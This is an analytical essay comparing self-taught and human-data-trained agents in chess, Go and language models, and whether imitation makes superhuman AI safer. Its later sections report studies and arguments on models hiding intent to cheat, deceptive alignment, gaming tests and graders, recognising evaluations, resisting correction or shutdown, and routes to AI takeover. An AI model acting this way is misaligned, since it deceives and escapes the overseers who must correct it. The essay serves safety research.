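Researchers have measured how well programs predict people more often than the reverse. The two are related, because someone trying to predict an unfamiliar agent will probably start by asking what a person would do in its place.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks that imitate players of different strengths. Each network learned from 12 million online games in one rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The paper compared Maia with Stockfish, a conventional engine, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that learns by self-play. The comparison excluded each player's first five moves, which people often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

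| Program | Source of its play | Best match with human moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish | Hand-written rules and search | 41.1% |
| Leela | Self-play | 46.0% |
| Maia | Human games | 52.9% |

Each Maia network predicted moves best for players rated near those it had trained on. Leela's versions weren't aimed at a particular rating, and one of them matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead didn't make it a better match for weak players than for strong ones, even in the most restricted version. A weakened engine may lose as often as a beginner but make different mistakes. Maia predicted people's moves better than Leela did, even when those moves were blunders.

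Later networks trained on human games have widened the gap. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested several programs on the same 11.3 million positions. BT4, a more recent Leela network, matched 43.1% of human moves, compared with 51.2% for Maia, 53.0% for its successor Maia-2 and 57.2% for Allie. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text.

The newest comparison comes close to holding the network design fixed. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one design used both to play strongly and to predict human moves. Trained on engine self-play, it made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of moves in Allie's collection of blitz games. Siu and Istead found that BT4, which uses the same family of designs, matched 41.3% on blitz games from that source. The networks differ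 in size and the two groups may have filtered the games differently, but the gap of 16 percentage points probably comes mostly from the training data.

No program is likely to get near 100% accuracy, because people facing the same position choose different moves. But some of the error comes from missing information. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) found that showing a network the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 points compared with showing it only the current position, and showing it the clock added another 2.4 points.

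### Strength and human-likeness

A chess program can play more like a human as it gets stronger. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight versions of Leela and list a best rate of matching human moves for five of them. That rate rose steadily with strength, from 26.3% for the weakest of the five to 46.0% for the strongest. A program that has just started self-play gives pieces away, so almost any improvement brings it closer to human play.

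However, Facebook AI (2019) found that ELF OpenGo's ability to predict professional moves levelled off within the first 10% of its training, while its strength kept increasing. AlphaGo Zero likewise became far stronger than the network trained on human games, but it matched professionals' moves less often.

Suppose the most popular human move is the best one in 70 positions out of 100 and a mistake in the other 30. A program that learns to play better will match people more often until it finds the best move in those 70 positions. After that, it can improve only in the other 30, where each mistake it corrects means one fewer match with people. Many positions also have several moves that win equally well. People tend to choose a familiar one, but self-play with a reward for winning doesn't favor that move.

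Looking ahead can have the same effect. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search just ten continuations before choosing, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved predictions slightly when a penalty kept its choices close to those of a model trained to imitate people. These results seem to conflict, but how much search helps also depends on how much the player calculates.

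*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, and added a description of each player's style. The table shows how often the player made the favoured move.

| Player's rating | Maia-3 alone | With engine evaluations and style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
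| Over 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% |

Most positions below a rating of 2800 had no engine evaluations, so we can't tell from the top row whether evaluations would have helped there. Above 2800, a version trained without them was hardly better than Maia-3. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided. Elite players calculate ahead, so a program that also does this can predict their moves better.

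Siu and Istead's results fit this. On recent tournament games, the self-taught network BT4 matched 47.7% of the players' moves, almost as many as Maia, a network trained on club-level games, which matched 48.6%. An agent that baffles an ordinary driver or chess player may be much less strange to an expert.

Carlson also found that accounts belonging to engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76–98% of the raw data for players rated over 3000. If no one had checked the accounts, a clone trained on this data would have learned largely from machines.

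### Go at a chosen rank

KataGo's developers have released a second network that imitates people and can run alongside the self-taught one. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it learned from a large number of games by human players of all ranks. Users can choose the rank it imitates, or choose professional play from a particular year. In one position from KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the network predicts that a 20-kyu player, close to a beginner, will just follow the opponent's last stone. For a 9-dan player, near the top of the amateur scale, it predicts an attack on a specific weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

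Carlson measured the network's accuracy. In the same experiment, Carlson also measured the share of professionals' moves that matched the top choice of a search using one of KataGo's older self-taught networks.

| Players | Human-trained network | Self-taught network with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | 52.3% | not comparable |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 53.5% | not comparable |
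| Professionals, 2014–15 | 52.1% | about 33% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 55.5% | about 36% |

The search ranked moves by expected score, and in Go several moves can be worth almost the same, so when its move differed from the professional's, the difference in value may have been small. Even so, someone who assumed KataGo would play the professional's move would usually be wrong.

Adding the search results to the human-trained network reduced its prediction error by about 2% for professionals but did not measurably reduce it for amateurs. As in chess, search seems to help predict only players who calculate a lot, although Carlson searched the amateurs' positions less thoroughly, which weakens the comparison.

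Human play is also changing. The forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* (2024) notes that professionals' use of the early 3-3 corner invasion shifted sharply in 2017 and 2018, just after self-taught programs appeared. A move that looked strange in 2016 could therefore be ordinary by 2019, even if the program that played it had not changed. An anchor cloned from older games would hold an agent to habits that professionals have since given up.

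### Teaching grandmasters to think like AlphaZero

People can also learn to predict an unfamiliar player by studying it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

The researchers first looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that might correspond to chess ideas. They kept a pattern only if another AI agent could learn the idea from examples and the idea contained information missing from human games. For each remaining idea, they picked positions that illustrated it, with AlphaZero's choice as the solution.

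Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve some of these puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

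The percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four grandmasters together improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player gained only one correct answer. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that practised without being taught, so some of the improvement could come from practice with this kind of puzzle or from an easier second set. In the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they call the human study preliminary.

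The correct answer was AlphaZero's move, so the scores also measure how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero. These players, some of the best in the world, got about one in four right at first. They would surely do better in ordinary positions, because the researchers had chosen positions where AlphaZero's ideas were new to people. But the selection could also make AlphaZero seem easier to predict, because the researchers kept only ideas that another agent could learn from examples. That excluded any ideas too complicated to teach, and those may cause the worst surprises.

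Human concepts may be easier to find in some layers of a network than in others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected concepts such as control of the centre in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive the network's stronger play. An observer who found familiar concepts in the early layers could still misjudge how the network uses them.

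### Would a second run behave alike?

Two runs of self-play can produce the same estimate of who should win but different ways of playing. *SAI* (2019) describes two runs of a Go program on a small 9-by-9 board. Both arrived at the same estimate of how many bonus points the second player needs for a fair game, but one run favoured opening on the 4-4 point and the other on the 5-5 point. These preferences kept changing slowly during training.

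This is consistent with the earlier argument about zero-sum games, which implies that fully trained players will get the same average result, but not that they will make the same moves. In games that need cooperation, differences in play can also lower the score, as cross-play tests and the two DORA runs in Diplomacy showed.

An anchor should make runs more alike, because it pulls all of them towards the same behaviour. In the earlier example of two cars choosing a side of the road, a run without an anchor settles on whichever side the copies happen to favour at the start. Now suppose an anchor keeps right 99% of the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, with the policy first in the KL divergence. If the copies currently keep right with probability p, the best penalised policy keeps right with odds of

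99 × exp[ 2 × (2p − 1) / 0.1 ] to 1

At p = 0.5, the odds are 99 to 1, so a run that starts at random moves to the right. The tipping point drops from 50% to about 37%. A run that began below the tipping point would still settle on the left, because the penalty for meeting other cars head-on would outweigh the anchor.

The traffic experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich fits this calculation, since a few observations were enough for separate runs to settle on the same side of the road. It doesn't show how similar anchored agents would be to each other in a game as complex as Diplomacy. Comparisons in Diplomacy and driving mostly scored each agent's strength, safety or likeness to people, but two agents that each match human choices in 55% of situations might agree with each other in as few as 10%.

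Agents from the same training run don't always agree either. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, the strongest version of Leela chose the same move as an earlier but still strong version 62% of the time, and the same move as the Maia network trained on 1900-rated players 63% of the time.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives people another way to predict what they will do. If the text is readable and reflects what the model will do, people can spot a bad plan before the model carries it out.

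*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that show how reinforcement learning can affect a model's written reasoning. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without supervised training on worked examples. It earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. Switching from English to Chinese halfway through a solution did not lower the reward.

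DeepSeek first trained the second model, R1, with supervised learning on thousands of readable solutions. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's tests. R1 still scored higher than R1-Zero on the competition, at 79.8%, but it also went through more stages of training.

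Comparing R1-Zero with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because both began as the same model, pretrained on a vast amount of text, most of it presumably written by people. That pretraining is why R1-Zero reasoned in words at all. Some of the readable solutions used to train R1 also came from R1-Zero, and people then cleaned them up. R1-Zero had a weak KL penalty too, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty couldn't stop R1-Zero from drifting gradually.

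Other studies disagree about how well reasoning stays readable as reinforcement learning grows. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, except Anthropic's Claude models, produced some reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, although their final answers were clear. Their reasoning was less readable on harder questions. The unreadable passages seemed to help the models answer, because accuracy fell by 53% when models could use only the readable parts. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether another model could work out facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially reduce this ability. Both results can be right, because a monitor may be able to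 extract one important fact from text that is hard to read.

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can teach it to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. DeepSeek's language reward is much milder because it concerns only the choice of words, but it doesn't make the reasoning more honest either.

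### Forecasts by people

None of these studies asked people to predict the behavior of both a self-taught agent and one trained on human data. Using move-matching scores instead means assuming that people expect an agent to act as a person would. That may be true at first, but people who played Overcooked with self-play agents soon learned to work around the agents' habits.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched part of a match between human players in a game new to them and predicted the next move at an early, middle or late stage. Their predictions gave the actual moves about as much probability as a computer model of a casual player did. To test which agents people can predict, researchers could replace the human players with agents, one trained by self-play from scratch and one anchored to human play, and ask participants to predict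 the result and likely mistakes as well as the next move.

The two agents would need to be equally strong, because people will fail to predict more of a stronger player's moves regardless of its training data. Participants should also predict moves both before and after watching many games. A self-taught agent with one odd but consistent habit might be hard to predict in the first game but easier to predict than the human-like agent by the fiftieth.

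## Would human data make a superhuman agent safer?

A superhuman agent would often do things that no person has demonstrated, so recordings of people can't show it what to do at every step. It might still learn from them what not to do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced agent trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Meanwhile, David Silver, lead author on the AlphaGo papers, has founded a company to build superhuman agents that do not imitate people.

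### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument is short.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.
5. So it probably won't do this.

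The conclusion covers extinction, not smaller harms such as rolling through stop signs or lying to allies. It also applies only to agents that learn by imitation alone.

If an imitator matches people except for one action in a million that no person would take, its training loss hardly changes, but it still takes about 1,000 strange actions in every billion. Seizing control, however, would take many coordinated steps. If a plan needs 20 strange actions in a row and they occur independently, its probability is 10⁻¹²⁰. The strange actions become dangerous only if something inside the network coordinates them, and most of the six counterarguments that Cohen and Hutter answer are attempts to explain how that could happen.

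*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves a related formal result. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control the whole time, its probability is also bounded when the imitator acts. But the proof is for the impractical imitator described earlier, which asks for help when it is uncertain.

The historical premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever been able to take total control, so we don't know how many people would have done it. A million fast copies of an imitator, all working together, would be in a situation that no demonstrator ever faced, like the kart at the edge of the track. The premise about extinction is stronger, since most people wouldn't want everyone dead however much power they had.

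### Copying a planner slightly wrong

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries about what an imitator learns from people who plan ahead.

1. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a network that imitates them well will probably learn to plan.
2. It won't learn exactly the process that people use.
3. It may therefore plan in ways that serve different goals. Such a planner would probably also pursue *instrumental goals*, such as gaining resources, because they help with almost any aim.

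In Krueger's example, the person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, but the imitator learns to plan without that limit. A factory manager might order enough parts to meet this month's target, while the imitator might try to secure the supply of parts forever.

Cohen and Hutter consider a sharper version of this argument, in which an imitator that favours simple rules may learn "do X as well as possible" because it is a simpler rule than "do X as a person would". They reply as follows.

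1. Training scores the network on all its data, not just on the cases where a person happened to act optimally.
2. A rule that acts like a person in most situations and optimally in a few is more complicated than a rule that acts like a person throughout.
3. Designers couldn't collect a dataset of purely optimal actions by accident or on purpose, because people generally can't recognise them.
4. No person has ever taken over the world just to make sure of finishing a task. Even the most careful human work is therefore easy to distinguish from the kind of planning that would be dangerous.

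A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose the limited and unlimited planners behave identically in 999 recordings out of 1,000. In the remaining one, the limited planner gives the person's action a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited planner gives it 0.01, which shifts the odds by a factor of 90 in favor of the limited planner. After 10,000 recordings, ten such cases have shifted the odds by a factor of 90¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁹.

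That works wherever the recordings distinguish the two planners. But, as in the hailstorm example, it doesn't help with planners that differ only in situations people never face, such as having the power to take over. Krueger was quite unsure how much the problem matters. He allowed that small errors in imitation might be harmless, and that designers might be able to rule out networks that plan.

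### Choosing what to think about

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made another of the six arguments. It starts from prediction rather than planning.

1. To imitate people, a network has to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about.
3. Some part of the network must make those decisions with a goal in mind, namely an accurate prediction.
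4. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. That part of the network will realise this and try to take control.

Suppose the network is predicting whether a driver will go at a junction, and the goal-directed part chooses whether to devote more computation to the oncoming traffic or to the driver's impatience. Cohen and Hutter argue that this part would have no reason to connect its choice with the outside world.

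1. To pursue a goal, the part needs a model of what its choices do.
2. In a narrow model, its choices affect only the calculation, up to the moment the prediction comes out. In a wide model, they also affect the world outside the computer.
3. Engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects before it finishes, so the narrow model explains everything that has happened so far.
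4. The narrow model is also simpler, so the part will probably use it and never consider taking over.

One objection is that the wide model adds no complexity, because a good predictor of people must already contain a lot of information about the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that, to evaluate a choice, the part must also compute what would happen if it chose differently, and that linking those hypothetical choices to a model of the Earth always adds complexity.

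The claim about computers is mostly true, but optimisation can find physical effects by chance, without any model of them, as when a circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved became a radio. That circuit was built for evolution to rewire, though, and an ordinary computer is much better insulated from its surroundings.

### Pretending to imitate

*Deceptive alignment*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, is probably the argument that has worried AI safety researchers most. It can also be applied to imitation.

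1. Training might produce a network containing a planner with a goal of its own.
2. The planner might work out that training changes the network whenever it imitates badly, and that its outputs will later affect the real world.
3. It would then imitate people well during training, to avoid being changed.
4. Once in use, it would pursue its own goal.
5. Its training record would look just as good as an honest imitator's, so training couldn't tell them apart.

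Hubinger and colleagues said only that this could happen, and their examples involved reinforcement learning, not imitation, as Cohen and Hutter point out. Cohen and Hutter also give a reply specific to imitators.

1. Predicting people doesn't require a belief that the world continues after the current calculation. A planner that cares about its future is therefore a less natural product of training than it seems.
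2. To pass as an imitator, the network must contain a component that works out what a person would do.
3. During training, the planner's only contribution is to approve that component's answer every time. Cohen and Hutter remark that a rock could do the job.
4. Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler, or reuse its connections for something that improves the predictions.
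5. The planner can't prevent this, because approving the answer is its only safe choice, and that leaves it no way to control how training changes the network.

If the same connections serve both the planner and the imitating component, the case is less clear. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs, then gradually loses the ability to name the artists if its training continues with pictures alone. They expect the planner to fade in the same way, but they call this part of the argument less than conclusive because it depends on the network's design. Neither side offers an experiment, and nobody has measured how long the fading would take, so training could end before the planner is gone.

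### Learning from experience

In the book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton predict that imitation will matter much less in future and that agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly from their own experience. Rewards would come from real-world measurements, such as costs, exam results or energy use.

Byrnes (2025), in *'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes Silver and Sutton's plan for keeping such agents under control. A neural network would turn a user's request into a reward. The reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wanted to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wanted to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and these reports would correct the reward over time. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimising user feedback at the top level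 and measurements at the level below, so that a little human data can guide a great deal of independent learning.

So their agents would still use human data, but the data would be people's judgements of the results rather than recordings of how people act. This matters for drift because feedback shows whether the user liked the outcome but contains little about the many things the user would never have done to get there.

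Silver is now trying to build such a system. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, Kahn (2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The UK government's fund Sovereign AI (2026) also invested, and describes the aim as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, one of the lead investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the planned "superlearner" will use no pre-training and no imitation. These statements describe ambitions and are not evidence about safety.

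One clear attraction of simulator learning for safety is that developers could place an agent among weaker agents before releasing it and watch whether it helps, ignores or exploits them. However, this test is reliable only if the agent doesn't know it is being tested. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

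### Why Byrnes expects indifference

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of agents much like the ones Silver and Sutton describe. He agrees with them that such agents are coming, but thinks their plan would produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates only while it benefits from doing so.

Some of his objections concern the reward. An agent rewarded for a user's recorded steps could force the user to exercise all day, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker and record 432,000 steps a day at five shakes a second.

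In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the user would complain about the paint shaker, and that feedback would correct the reward. Byrnes accepts that training an agent, spotting a fault and fixing it works well today. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and plan around it, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. The agent might then hide the fault until it was too late to fix. For the same reason, a long record of successful fixes would be weak evidence that the next one will work.

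Byrnes's deeper objection is that watching people doesn't make an agent want to behave like them. In his example, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream and bothers nobody, but gains no motive to queue unless they already want ice cream. Most people also have some desire to follow the norm for its own sake, which Byrnes attributes to social drives built into the brain's reward system. Nobody knows how to write those drives into a reward function.

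He thinks language models are different because pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. If the next letter in a human text is "a", the model learns to write "a", whether or not there is any reason to. Kindness in such a model is therefore some evidence that it has picked up human habits. It would be no evidence of this in an agent trained purely by reinforcement, because a callous agent would also act kindly for as long as kindness was rewarded.

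Byrnes is far more certain of the bad outcome than he can justify without experiments. But the traffic experiments described earlier fit his point about norms, since self-taught agents showed no tendency to follow another group's customs. Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that future reward functions will be written in code rather than ordinary language, which makes it harder to specify what people mean.

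### Knowing people well enough to fool them

Human data also teaches an agent about people, and an agent that can predict how people will react can also work out how to manipulate them. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that this kind of knowledge has dangers.

Their example is an AI that designs a city's transport system. If the AI knows nothing about people and its plan still impresses the engineers, the plan is probably good. An AI with a detailed model of what engineers approve of may instead have found a plan that merely looks good to them, so their approval is no longer an independent check. The robot hand that hovered between the object and the camera fooled its judges without any model of them, and an agent with such a model could presumably fool them much more reliably.

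The game Diplomacy gives a small example of the difference. Cicero could deceive England about the North Sea because it had learned to write messages that people believe. DORA, which learned without human games, could betray a neighbour on the map but had no way to talk the neighbour into feeling safe first.

Christiano's account of how an AI system might resist control also depends on the system understanding people. According to Gibbs, Christiano says the system could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and leave the public unsure whether the AI, a company or a government was to blame. This would be much harder for an agent that had never encountered human language or politics.

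An agent trained without human data would stay ignorant of people only if it never interacted with them. Silver and Sutton's agents would learn from conversations with users and from their satisfaction, and could discover by trial and error what makes users report that they are happy. Keeping an agent from modeling people is more realistic for narrow work, such as checking proofs or designing circuits, which it can do without interacting with anyone.

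### Which human traits matter?

An agent trained to imitate humans picks up their traits indiscriminately, and most of those traits have nothing to do with safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses which traits matter for safety in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He argues that an AI with quite alien motivations can still be safe, as long as those motivations lead it to act safely in the situations it actually encounters.

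If that is right, a superhuman Go player's unusual openings are harmless, and so is a robot's odd way of wiggling a plug. It matters more whether the agent leaves people in charge, tells them the truth, and understands words such as "harm" as they do when it meets something new. Human data may be hardest to replace for the last of these. An agent that has learned not to harm patients in ten hospitals has to extend the idea to an eleventh, and many extensions fit the first ten equally well. People's judgements are the best available guide to which one they meant.

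Other human traits would make a powerful agent more dangerous. People resist being killed, favour their friends and often seek power. A faithful imitator of an ambitious person might object to being switched off for ordinary human reasons, even without a hidden planner.

The choice of person matters too. Byrnes puts the share of people with innate social drives at over 95%. If an imitator reproduced people in proportion to their numbers, up to 50,000 in a million copies could lack those drives. Cohen and Hutter need only the weaker claim that very few people would accept extinction. But even a very small share of such people may be too dangerous when there are many powerful copies, so designers would want to choose their demonstrators rather than record whoever was available.

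### After heavy reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter's reassurance covers agents that only imitate people, not those that imitate people first and then learn from rewards. They contrast imitators with agents trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without burdening imitators. As Cohen and colleagues describe them, the leading language models would be among the restricted agents, because they are reinforcement learners kept close to a predictive model by a KL penalty, which is not a reliable safeguard.

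Reinforcement learning weakens each of Cohen and Hutter's replies. An imitator that plans without limits fits the recordings worse than one that plans like a person, but reinforcement learning favours it if it earns more reward. A hidden planner is useless to an imitator, but it may help a reinforcement learner earn reward, so training may not remove it. An agent that acts and sees the results also has good evidence that its choices affect the outside world, which justifies the wide model's extra complexity.

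Human data can make a bad behaviour rare at first, but if later reinforcement learning rewards that behaviour, the data may only delay its spread. Suppose an imitator cheats on a test once in a million attempts. If it never trains on rewards, it keeps cheating at that rate. But if cheating earns a higher score, and each round of reinforcement learning doubles the odds of it, then after 20 rounds the odds have risen by a factor of about a million and the agent cheats roughly half the time.

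The delay can still be valuable because it gives developers time to notice the cheating and fix the test. In April 2025, Byrnes thought that language models still got most of their abilities from pretraining, and he found their apparent niceness mildly encouraging. He also saw small but growing amounts of callous behaviour as reinforcement learning contributed more to their abilities.

Christiano is much more worried about the systems companies are building now. In the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military.

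Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* Christiano's worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Today's leading models learned from an enormous amount of human writing before this grading began, so if he is right, learning from human data first is not enough to protect us.

Christiano's warning is an expert's forecast. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk of a takeover in the following year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. According to Patel's summary, better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
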